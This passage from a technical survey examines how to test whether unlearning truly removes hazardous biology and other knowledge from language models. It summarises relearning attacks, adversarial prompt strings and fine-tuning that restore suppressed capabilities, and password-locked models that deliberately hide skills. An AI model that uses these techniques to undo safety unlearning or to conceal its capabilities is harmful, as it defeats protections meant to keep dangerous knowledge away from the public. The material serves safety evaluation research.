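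Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) directly compared knowledge from pretraining with knowledge from fine-tuning, using two models that process both images and text. They paired real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with invented ones. The models already knew the real subjects and learned the invented ones through fine-tuning. With identical unlearning settings, scores on the invented subjects collapsed within the first pass through the data, while scores on the real ones fell much more slowly. The difference was smaller when averaged over eight unlearning methods, because some methods barely worked and others badly damaged the model.

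Chew and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. A developer can undo fine-tuning by going back to the weights from before it, which costs none of the knowledge that the model had then. Knowledge from pretraining has no such earlier version to go back to. Under certain assumptions, removing it must damage other knowledge by at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\,\gamma}{K} > 0$$

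Here γ is how far the score on the unwanted knowledge has to fall, and K is an upper bound on how much that score can change per unit of movement in the weights, so the weights must move by at least γ/K. μ describes how quickly such movement harms other knowledge, and ε₀ is an upper bound on how much the movement could initially improve it.

The proof assumes that the harm grows with the square of the distance moved in any direction. That is close to assuming that the two kinds of knowledge are entangled, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge that it's a strong assumption. Their experiments changed only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, and measured the models' answers without testing whether the knowledge would return. So their results show that recently taught facts disappear faster from a model's answers. The evidence that those facts are also easier to remove from the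 weights comes mainly from the birthdays.

Yu and colleagues found that the most recently learned material was usually the slowest to unlearn. They compared one round of fine-tuning with another, not fine-tuning with pretraining, so their finding need not contradict these results.

A method that passes a test on invented facts may fail on real biology. Six of the eight earlier multimodal benchmarks that Chew and colleagues list test only knowledge the model learned in fine-tuning. Whether a test uses fine-tuned or pretrained knowledge can also affect which methods look best. In *Editing as Unlearning* (2025), standard unlearning methods did better on fine-tuned knowledge, while methods designed to edit individual facts did better on pretrained knowledge.

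*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, adds that models tend to forget recently taught facts during any further training. An evaluator who uses such facts could fine-tune a copy of the model on unrelated text for as many steps as the unlearning took. If the copy forgets just as much, little of the forgetting can be attributed to the unlearning method.

### Facts that are hidden separately

RTT relies on fine-tuning on the facts in T to also undo the hiding of those in V. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that it may fail if a method hides each fact differently, for instance in a different layer. Accuracy on V could then stay near chance even though every fact was still in the weights, and the test would wrongly indicate that the facts were gone.

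In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately built something similar. They split WMDP questions into groups A, B and C, then trained the model to unlearn A while keeping B and C, then A and B while keeping C, and finally all three. They aimed to give A a separate layer of suppression that fine-tuning on C wouldn't remove.

With ordinary RMU, fine-tuning on C raised the score on A to 43%. With the layered version, the score on A reached only 26%, about what guessing would produce. But when Qian and colleagues fine-tuned on raw text about C instead of exam questions, the score on A reached 36%. Some knowledge of A had probably survived, although the raw text may also have taught the model a little about A. The protection also depended on the order, since fine-tuning the layered model on A brought the score on C back to 50%.

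In the tests that measured recovery of A, the fine-tuning examples included nothing from A. A random T, like Deeb and Roger's, would contain facts from all three groups and so would probably undo every layer of suppression. That is a good reason for the evaluator, not the developer, to choose the split at random after the unlearning is finished. A random split wouldn't help if each fact were hidden independently of the others, or if the facts were hidden behind a password, a possibility raised in the discussion under the companion post.

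Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, proved that relearning some associations improves a linear network's recall of the rest if it forgot because its weights drifted randomly, but worsens it if the weights shrank towards zero. Yet if every weight had halved, doubling them all would bring everything back. A flat or falling score on V therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone.

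### Skills have no separate parts

With skills, improvement on held-out examples can be a sign of ordinary learning. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes a test for a model that had learned to give wrong sums. The test fine-tunes the model on the correct answers to 57 of 81 additions and holds back the other 24. If the model then gets those 24 right as well, the manual interprets this as the model having relearned arithmetic.

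If the 81 items were random birthdays, the same result would show that the answers were already in the weights. With addition problems, the model could instead have worked out the rule from the 57 examples. Splitting the items differently wouldn't help, because the rule for adding is the same in every part. The same is true of writing code or planning an experiment.

For a skill, the evaluator therefore has to give the tested model and a model that never had the skill the same practice, then compare them, as Lee and colleagues did with arithmetic. The excess over the reference works for skills too, because it subtracts what a model without the skill would have learned from that practice.

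## When a fine-tuning test gives the wrong answer

A fine-tuning test can wrongly indicate that a capability remains if the training teaches the model the answers or makes it a better guesser. It can wrongly indicate that the capability is gone if the model still has the knowledge but the training doesn't bring it out, either because the evaluator chose unsuitable training text or settings or because the model is too damaged to respond.

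### When the test supplies the answers

Feng and colleagues demonstrated a false presence with Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed. TOFU is a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They turned it into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten per author, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. The model's accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, although it had no knowledge of the authors before fine-tuning. An evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would probably conclude that facts about the authors had survived in the weights.

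Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to spurious correlations in TOFU. They expected no improvement because they treat the questions as about different people, but TOFU has ten questions per author, so this may be wrong. If they drew the 500 training questions at random, more than nine in ten of the remaining questions would concern an author who also appeared in the training set, and one fact about an author can help with another. The model may also have become better at answering multiple-choice questions. Whatever the cause, the floor rose during the test, so a floor measured before fine-tuning would have been too low.

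Prompts can carry answers into a model too. The string-search attack described earlier comes from Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Their 100-token string raised an RMU model's score on WMDP-Bio from 29.9% to 53.9%. Feng and colleagues compared the information in that many right answers with the information that such a string can hold:

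$$1300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits needed}$$

$$100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits available}$$

Each answer is one of four letters and takes two bits to specify, while a token chosen from about 32,000 can encode about 15 bits. The string is therefore long enough to contain the answers, so the higher score might not reflect any knowledge left in the model.

The first figure is actually too high, because it charges two bits even for the answers that a guesser would get right for free. If the four letters are equally likely and nothing else gives the answers away, the least information that allows a model to get only a share e of them wrong is

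$$\text{bits per question} = 2 - H(e) - e \log_2 3$$

where H(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a given answer is wrong. Blind guessing (e = 0.75) needs zero bits. A score of 55% needs 0.29 bits per question, or about 380 bits for 1,300 questions, so the string has room for almost four times as much as it needs.

But a string long enough to hold the answers doesn't necessarily contain them. The search used only six exam questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. It also compared the unlearned model's activations with the original's, which could have added a little more information. The unlearned model would then have had to use the string as an answer key to more than 1,200 other questions, which seems very unlikely. A shortcut is more plausible, such as "choose the longest option", which takes only a few tokens and would score 46% on this exam.

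Counting bits can therefore show that a prompt is too short to contain an answer key, which for this score would mean about 25 tokens or fewer. It can't show that a longer prompt contains one, and it can't rule out shortcuts at any length.

Feng and colleagues' other evidence is the string described earlier, which raised an ordinary small model's score. They found the string by searching on a copy of the model that had memorised the exam. The search used only seven questions. The ordinary model had presumably learned some biology in pretraining, so the string may have helped it use what it already knew. A second string, found with a copy that had not memorised the exam, would have shown how much of the gain came from the memorised answers.

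One proposal is an injection budget, which would require evaluators to disclose how much information a test could add and keep it within a fixed limit. The proposal suggests two measures, both described as heuristic. One is the number of bits available to the attacker, and the other is how much the same training improves performance on questions it shouldn't help with. Counting bits is nearly useless for fine-tuning, because a single 3,000-token biology paper has room for 45,000 bits at 15 bits per token and would take thousands even when heavily compressed. A much better measure is how much the same fine-tuning improves a model that never saw the dangerous data, because this counts only what the fine-tuning taught.

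### Recovery from text that contains no answers

Some training sets restore scores even though they are too small or too remote from the subject to teach a model much about it. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU version of Zephyr-7B on five examples, and its WMDP-Bio score rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. The five examples came from the forget set, according to Łucki and colleagues' own results table, although Feng and colleagues describe them as coming from the retain set, which would make the result more striking.

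The retain set, which contains material such as general biology, worked nearly as well. Fine-tuning on ten examples from it raised the RMU model to 61.6%, while MMLU scores fell by less than two points. The same ten examples raised an NPO model from 29.5% to 52.7% and a model trained to refuse hazardous questions from 27.9% to 57.0%. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully.

After training on ten general biology texts, the RMU model answered about 400 more questions correctly, and the texts can't contain that many answers. Some of the gain could come from the model recovering its ability to guess, but even measured from the strong-filter model's 40%, it regained 89% of the original model's advantage ((61.6 − 40) / (64.4 − 40)). Unrelated training doesn't seem to help a model that lacks the knowledge, since Wikipedia text didn't improve O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

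The August 2026 study discussed earlier went further from biology and fine-tuned its six unlearned models on school mathematics problems.

| Method | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
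| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |

The RMU model regained 92% of what it had lost, bringing it close to the original's 73.2%. It can't have learned biology from school mathematics, and better general performance can't explain the gain because its MMLU score fell slightly, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

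The gradient-difference model's result is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning raised its WMDP-Bio score by 27.7 points and its MMLU score by 29.8. Before fine-tuning, the model scored close to chance on both exams, so it had probably lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject. Regaining that ability would raise both scores even if unlearning had completely removed the hazardous biology knowledge.

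For this model, the final score of 54% on WMDP-Bio is more informative than the rise. If a model with the same general ability but no hazardous knowledge would score 40%, the other 14 points would have to come from knowledge in the weights. If it would score 52%, that knowledge would account for only about 2 points. Only testing a model never trained on the hazardous knowledge could show which baseline is closer to the truth. The NPO-ILU model's score of 44.3% is similarly hard to interpret. That model still wrote incoherent text, so the study attributes its gain to a change in which answer letter it favoured.

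### Text that shares a topic or a sentence pattern

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built BLUR, a benchmark that includes fine-tuning texts at three levels of relevance to the forgotten material. For models that had unlearned facts about Harry Potter, the texts were descriptions of Harry Potter, general writing about wizards and magic, and Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless filler text. They measured how much the models' answers overlapped with the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the overlap was 0.29. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.49 with the descriptions and 0.35 with the writing about magic, but left it at 0.29 with the filler. They concluded that fine-tuning on more relevant text recovers more of the forgotten material.

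Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found two problems with that comparison. Hu and colleagues trained for one pass through each text, so models got more training steps on the longer texts. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a score taken at the end could miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of steps and reported the best score from any point in training, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even training on the filler restored about as much knowledge as training on the descriptions.

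Overlap with the original model's answers is also a weak measure of knowledge. On BLUR's hazardous-knowledge questions, the model treated with gradient ascent wrote very unnatural text. Training it on almost anything could make it more fluent, and fluent answers share common words and phrases with the original answers even when the facts are wrong.

Yoon and colleagues' main experiment avoids this by counting an answer as recovered only if it contains an invented author's exact full name. They had a model unlearn ten TOFU authors, then tried two kinds of fine-tuning questions. One kind asked about other details of the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names, in nearly the same words as the test questions, but for different authors. They measured the similarity between two texts s₁ and s₂ as

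$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edits needed to turn } s_1 \text{ into } s_2}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. The name questions had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on questions about the forgotten authors never brought back their names, however long it lasted, even though the fine-tuning question in the example that Yoon and colleagues print includes the forgotten author's name. Fine-tuning on name questions about other authors brought the forgotten names back within a few steps. That training text contained none of those names, so they must have still been in the weights. An evaluator who had used only questions about the forgotten authors would have wrongly reported that the names were gone.

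Yoon and colleagues argue that unlearning mostly suppresses the wording that the answers share, such as "The full name of the author is", and affects the names themselves less. Training on other authors restores the wording, and the model then produces the forgotten names again.

They then reworded the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning, and after 50 unlearning steps, fine-tuning no longer recovered the names. This may be a better way to unlearn, but the rewording also lowered the similarity between the fine-tuning questions and the forget set from 0.45 to 0.22, about the level at which fine-tuning on the earlier questions had recovered nothing. A fair test of this method would also vary the wording of the fine-tuning questions.

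Feng and colleagues saw a related effect with biology. They unlearned one model on exam questions and another on research papers, then fine-tuned copies of each model on one format or the other. Recovery tended to need fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. An evaluator who doesn't know how the developer unlearned the material should therefore try fine-tuning on more than one format.

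### Settings that recover nothing

The training procedure can decide the result as much as the text does. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, varied it on a small Llama model that had unlearned a tenth of the TOFU data. They measured recovery by extraction strength:

$$\text{extraction strength} = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|}$$

Here |y| is the length of the correct answer and k is the number of answer tokens the evaluator must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. If a model needs 15 tokens of a 20-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.25.

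The table shows the effect of the learning rate, given as multiples of the lowest rate tested. The pruned model comes from the paper's own method, which zeroes the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. The fine-tuning text included both sets.

| Learning rate | Never-trained | RMU | NPO | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
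| 1× | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| 2× | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 4× | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| 10× | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 |
| 20× | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |

At the lowest learning rate, the RMU model appears to have less knowledge of the authors than a model never trained on them. At twice that rate, it recovers far more than the other models. At the highest rate, all four models look similar again, but only because the fine-tuning has damaged them. For example, the general score of the model never trained on the authors fell from 0.593 to 0.446.

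The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights, mattered even more. With plain stochastic gradient descent, no model recovered anything. With Adafactor, every model's general ability collapsed. Adagrad took the RMU model to 0.597 without reducing its general score. Chen and colleagues used the highest learning rate for all of these runs, but different optimisers work best at different rates, so plain gradient descent might have worked at another rate. An evaluator who had tried only plain gradient descent at the highest rate would have reported that all the unlearning methods had succeeded.

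Which method looked best depended on the text used for fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the retain set alone, the RMU model had an extraction strength of 0.039, compared with 0.097 for NPO and 0.099 for the pruned model. After fine-tuning on the forget set alone, RMU still had the lowest, at 0.038. After fine-tuning on both sets, it had by far the highest, at 0.461. Shorter training may explain part of the gap between the forget-set result and the combined result, because the forget set is much smaller than the retain set and one pass through it takes fewer steps. But training on the retain set alone took nearly as many steps as training on both, so length probably explains little of the gap between those two results.

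Part of the explanation may be that fine-tuning changes only the weights that its text uses. In a layer that computes outputs $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij} x_j$, the gradient of the loss L for each weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i} \, x_j$$

If the input $x_j$ is zero on all of the fine-tuning text, the gradient doesn't change the weight that multiplies it. If an unlearning method changes only weights like this, its changes will survive training on unrelated text, even if training on some text about the forgotten subject would reverse them. Fine-tuning on school mathematics therefore helps avoid a false presence (concluding that a removed capability remains) but risks a false absence (concluding that a remaining capability is gone).

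Each of these results applies to a particular model and may not hold for others made with the same method. Chen and colleagues tested a second RMU model, made from the same original model with the same forget set, and fine-tuning it on the retain set alone raised its score from 0.056 to 0.291.

### Models too damaged to recover

A model can resist fine-tuning because unlearning has ruined it. Ataee and Triantafillou gave the same limited fine-tuning to 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much accuracy each regained on the hazardous questions, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. They also measured how far unlearning had changed each weight's influence on three kinds of text: the forget set, related material that the model should keep, and general text from Wikipedia. For a collection of texts C, the influence of weight θᵢ is the average squared gradient of the loss:

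$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{x \in C} \left( \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^2$$

They combined these values over all the weights they examined and expressed the change from the original as a percentage.

| Methods | Change on forget set | Change on general text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | up to 0.1% | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
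| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0 to 1.2 points |

Fine-tuning restored far less accuracy after gradient ascent than after RMU, where it restored 27.4 points, but this doesn't show that gradient ascent is more robust. The methods in the last row had also changed how the model handled general text, and its scores on general subjects had fallen sharply. Fine-tuning restored nothing after ATU, RSV and Obliviate for a different reason, which is that they had barely changed the model and there was no loss to recover from. The same method can have a large effect on one model and almost none on another, as RSV took Zephyr-7B down to 27.9% in the opening example.

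The measurement on general text distinguishes real resistance from collapse, but in this experiment an ordinary exam on other subjects would have done so with less effort. Ataee and Triantafillou found that the two agreed closely on general material. They also warn that a large change on the forget set doesn't prove removal, since it may only reflect suppression.

A model whose general ability has collapsed can still retain knowledge that its scores don't show. In the August 2026 study, the gradient-difference model had also fallen to chance on both exams, yet training on school mathematics raised its scores above 54% on each. The scores of Ataee and Triantafillou's gradient-difference model stayed low after a different, limited training run. If general ability hasn't returned by the end of a test, a low score on hazardous questions is inconclusive, because longer or better-chosen training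 might raise both.

A model can also seem robust because the capability was never removed. Chen and colleagues added random noise to many of the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The noise lowered its score on the cybersecurity part of WMDP only from 58.3% to 56.2%, and fine-tuning then lowered it to 53.5%. If we look only at the change during fine-tuning, the noised model seems more robust than their pruned model, which went from 42.9% to 41.7%. The starting scores make the mistake obvious, so a report on a recovery test should always include them.

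Every 100 training steps, *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) multiplies a safety score (the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong) by a capability score (its average accuracy on three general exams), then adds up the products over the whole run. A model that becomes safe only by losing its general abilities gets a low total.

One version of Llama 3 8B had a defence called TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The model averaged 0.917 for safety but only 0.144 for capability, and came last of 11 models. The safety score should itself have raised suspicion, because it means the model got only about 8% of the four-option questions right, while guessing would get 25%. The model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

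Multiplying the two scores still loses information. A model with a safety score of 0.8 and a capability score of 0.4 gets the same product as one with 0.4 and 0.8, although the second answers most of the hazardous questions. Models without special defences ranked first and second, possibly because they knew less biology to begin with. Dahlgren and Muhamed used only 100 questions per exam, so each score has a standard error of up to five points. The two curves are more useful than the total because they show whether the hazardous score rose while the model was still working.

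### Controls that need the same training

Chen and colleagues' never-trained model shows how much a model without the knowledge can learn from the test itself. The table gives extraction strength after repeated passes through the combined forget and retain sets.

| Passes | Never-trained | RMU | NPO | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
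| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

After ten passes, the never-trained model scored 0.365, higher than the NPO model's score after three. Without the never-trained model for comparison, an evaluator might take a score of 0.365 as proof that the knowledge had survived. The NPO and pruned models still learned much faster than the never-trained one, so they probably kept some information about the authors.

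The original model should get the same training as the tested model, both to catch gains that any model would make and to check whether the training is destructive. If the original model's score falls, the training is destructive, and a low score for the tested model is little evidence that the capability is gone.

Another control is a model known to be hiding the knowledge, like the one Deeb and Roger built with invented birthdays. If the training can't bring the knowledge out of that model, failing to bring it out of the tested model isn't evidence that the knowledge is gone. Chen and colleagues more simply ignore any setting in which no unlearned model recovers much. That rule works when at least one model is known to be hiding something, but if every method had succeeded, it would throw out all the evidence of success.

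Fine-tuning can recover a capability under one setting but not another, so the evaluator should try several learning rates, optimisers and kinds of text. The highest of many noisy scores will be too high by chance, though, so the evaluator can choose the setting on half of the questions and report the score on the other half. The evaluator should run the same search on the controls, so that the comparison uses every model's best result.

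General ability needs to be tracked throughout the test, and differences in it can also distort comparisons between methods. Chen and colleagues' pruned model started with a general score of 0.405, compared with 0.581 for RMU, so its slow recovery might have been a sign of damage. They therefore applied both methods at several strengths and compared only models with similar general scores. The pruned models still recovered 1.9 to 4.9 times less than the RMU models.

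If there is no reference model that was trained without the dangerous material, the evaluator can start by fine-tuning the unlearned model on a few examples of unrelated text. If its score on the dangerous capability recovers sharply while its general ability holds steady, that is strong evidence that the knowledge was still there, because the model couldn't have learned it from that text. If the score stays low, the evaluator can try text closer to the subject and to the format of the unlearning data. Any recovery at that stage could be new learning, and the evaluator can't tell how much is new without a reference model.

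## Combining the tests into a verdict

Suppose a developer has unlearned hazardous biology from Alder, a hypothetical model with seven billion weights, and wants to release it. Alder's scores are invented, but a real evaluator would do the same calculations. The developer still has the original model and has also trained a model of the same design on text filtered to remove hazardous biology, which serves as the never-trained reference.

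### Stating the claim and the margin

WMDP-Bio answers are partly guessable, so even a model without the hazardous knowledge would fail a strict test for zero information. The developer therefore makes a stated-effort claim: if an attacker has Alder's weights and spends up to $10,000, Alder will score at most five points higher on the exam than the reference does after the same attack. The exam is the 868 robust questions, which exclude those that models could answer from the options alone. The main attack is fine-tuning, applied in the same amount to all three models.

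| | Original | Alder | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 58.0% | 27.0% | 33.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 59.0% | 35.5% | 34.0% |

The developer measured the floor at 34.0%. Before fine-tuning, Alder scored 6.5 points below the reference, probably because unlearning had disrupted how it handled biology questions. After fine-tuning, it scored 1.5 points above the reference. The original scored 25 points above the reference, so Alder seems to have kept about 6% of the original's advantage.

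The five-point margin is a fifth of that advantage. The developer has to set it before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to pick a margin that Alder meets. The developer also has to judge how many points would help an attacker, because the exam is only a proxy. It helps to state the margin as a share of the original's lead as well as in points. On the same 868 questions, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model led their strong-filter model by only 8.5 points, so a model could keep more than half of that lead and still meet a five-point margin.

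### Why "no significant difference" is not "no capability"

If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.355 \times 0.645}{868} + \frac{0.340 \times 0.660}{868}} \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

Alder's lead of 1.5 points is smaller than one standard error, so it is not significant on an ordinary significance test. But that test's default assumption is that the models are equal, so using fewer questions makes the test easier to pass. With 87 questions, even a lead of 14 points would not be significant. With all 868, the test would still fail to detect a true lead of five points about four times in ten.

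An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the developer. It starts by assuming that the true lead is at least as large as the margin m, and the model passes only if the data make that implausible. If d is the observed lead, the condition is

$$d + 1.645 \times \text{SE} < m$$

The left side is a one-sided 95% upper bound. For Alder it is 1.5 + 1.645 × 2.29, or about 5.3 points, so Alder does not meet the five-point margin.

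This result is inconclusive. It doesn't show that the knowledge is still there, because the corresponding lower bound is −2.3 points and a true lead of zero is also plausible. A model exactly as ignorant as the reference would fail this test about 29% of the time. If the lower bound were below −5, the evaluator could not rule out that Alder was doing much worse than an ignorant model, which would point to damage or suppression.

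### What pairing the questions changes

Both models answered the same questions, and an analysis that ignores this wastes information. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for paired scores, where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

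Suppose that both models got 203 questions right, only Alder got another 105 right, only the reference got another 92 right, and both missed 468. The correlation is then 0.5, which lowers the standard error to 1.6 points and the upper bound to 4.2, so Alder now meets the margin on the same questions. Any correlation above about 0.13 would have been enough. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models, but the evaluator should calculate the correlation from the actual answers, since two models guessing at random wouldn't agree more often than chance.

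Related questions have the opposite effect. If ten questions depend on the same fact, they provide less evidence than ten separate ones, and the evaluator should treat them as a cluster. With d̄ as the average difference between the models and $d_{ic}$ as their difference on question i in cluster c, Miller's paired formula becomes

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (d_{ic} - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

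On three public exams, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error of a single model's score by factors of 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05. An increase of about a third would be enough to make Alder miss the margin again. Deeb and Roger found near-duplicates in WMDP, so this is a real concern.

A developer can work out in advance how many questions the test needs. Adapting Miller's sample-size formula to a one-sided margin gives

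$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2\,\omega^2}{(m - d_{\text{true}})^2}$$

for an 80% chance of passing, where ω² is the variance of the difference on a single question. With Alder's paired answers, ω² is about 0.227. If Alder were truly equal to the reference, about 560 questions would be enough. If it truly led by 1.5 points, the test would need about 1,140, so the developer was slightly lucky to pass with 868.

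These error bars treat the questions as a sample from a larger set. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. It notes that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set. A claim about hazardous biology concerns the wider set, because an attacker won't ask only the benchmark's questions. No error bar accounts for the difference between questions like those on WMDP-Bio and the knowledge needed for an actual weapon.

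### What more training runs change

Pairing removes some of the random variation that comes from the choice of questions, but none that comes from training. Variation between training runs of Alder doesn't matter for this claim, because the developer is releasing one particular model. It does matter for the reference, which represents every model the filtered recipe could have produced.

Suppose that references trained with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training, vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With R references, the standard error is roughly

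$$\sqrt{1.6^2 + \frac{1.5^2}{R}}$$

With one reference, this is 2.2 points and the upper bound rises to 5.1, just over the margin, so Alder fails despite the pairing. With four references, if the average lead stays at 1.5 points, the bound is 4.4 and Alder passes. Training three more seven-billion-weight references is expensive, but a developer with only one can at least estimate the variation from smaller models.

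### Positive and negative controls

Alder's result is informative only if the attack can find hidden knowledge. To check that it can, the evaluator runs the full test on a positive control, which should fail. A positive control is a model that certainly has the capability but doesn't show it, like the hidden-birthdays model described earlier.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such controls by training models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. They say a model exhibits a capability if it performs well on typical prompts, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt brings out that performance. A prompt that supplies the capability, such as one containing a French dictionary for a translation task, doesn't count. The capability is hidden from a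 tester who doesn't know the right prompt.

They then tried to recover the locked skills by fine-tuning without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the performance. MMLU's multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. An evaluator who used only a handful of examples could therefore miss knowledge tested by an exam like WMDP-Bio. Poor demonstrations recovered only part of the performance, however many there were. On a task that involved explaining mistakes in code, even good demonstrations left a large gap. But fine-tuning on one kind of problem often unlocked skills on others, including skills locked with a different password.

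Unlearning may hide a capability in a different way than a password does, so the controls should include models treated with methods known to leave knowledge behind, such as RMU. Some controls should hide only a small part of the original model's advantage, since a hidden lead of eight points is harder to detect than one of 25.

Suppose Alder's evaluator builds 20 positive controls and the test catches 18. The estimated miss rate is 10%, but with so few controls the one-sided 95% upper bound is 28%. Even if the test had caught all 20, the bound would be 14%. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, the evaluator would need 59 controls with no misses.

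The miss rate limits what a pass can show:

$$\text{odds of presence after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{miss rate}}{\text{share of ignorant models that pass}}$$

Many unlearning methods have failed, so suppose the evaluator starts with a 70% probability that Alder still has the capability. If nine in ten ignorant models pass, then a pass lowers that probability to 21% when the test's miss rate is 10%, but only to 42% when the miss rate is 28%. These numbers depend heavily on the starting estimate and on how closely the controls resemble Alder, but they still show why a pass on a weak test shouldn't change anyone's mind very much.

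Negative controls measure how often models without the knowledge pass. The reference can't be its own control, so the evaluator needs another never-trained model. One useful control is a reference put through the same unlearning as Alder, because it shows what the unlearning and the fine-tuning do to a model that never had the knowledge. Feng and colleagues' experiment with invented authors was a negative control that failed, because the score of the model without the knowledge rose too.

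If the evaluator improves the test after seeing which controls it missed, they need fresh controls to measure the new miss rate, because the test is now fitted to the old ones. Multiplying the miss rates of several tests is also risky. Two tests that each miss 20% of hidden capabilities would together miss 4% if their misses were independent, but 20% if they missed the same models. Running every control through all the tests measures the combined miss rate directly.

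### When the tests disagree

| Disagreement | Likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing a component removes the score, but the best constant does not | The zeros misled later layers, and the rest of the model can still answer | Disable possible backups too, then refit the constant |
| Outputs match the reference, but the tested model relearns much faster | The weights kept something that the outputs don't show | Compare with a never-trained model that had as much general training |
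| Recovery occurs only in letter-scored answers | The model guesses better or favours one letter, though it may have knowledge it can't put into words | Shuffle the options and score the reference in every format |
| Biology text restores the score, but unrelated text does not | The model learned something new, or the unrelated text didn't reach hidden knowledge | Fine-tune the reference on the same biology text |
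| The target direction and a matched one both restore the score | Steering repaired general damage, or both directions carry the same signal | Compare the directions and steer the reference with each |
| The biology score stays at the floor, and general ability is low | The model is too damaged for a conclusion | Restore general ability, then repeat the test |
| The tested model passes, and so does a model known to hide the capability | The test can't find that kind of hiding | Strengthen the test and use fresh controls |

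Fine-tuning, like prompt attacks, can restore accuracy as measured by answer letters. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models, accuracy on WMDP-Bio tended to return to the original level if they scored the letters, but not if they scored the answer texts, especially for NPO. They recommend reporting leakage in every format, because a model that can still produce the information in another format hasn't unlearned it.

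One well-controlled recovery of the knowledge outweighs several tests that found nothing. A model can fail to show knowledge for many reasons, but it can appear to have knowledge it lacks only if the test supplied the answer or the model guessed. Averaging the results, or counting how many tests the model passed, would therefore be a mistake.

The adversarial compression ratio is one-sided in this way. It divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. If the shortest prompt for a 60-token passage is ten tokens, the ratio is six. The prompt is too short to contain the passage, so much of the passage must have come from the weights, unless any fluent model could have predicted it. Feng and colleagues recommend such tests as a strict standard, where a positive result is strong evidence that unlearning failed and a negative result is inconclusive.

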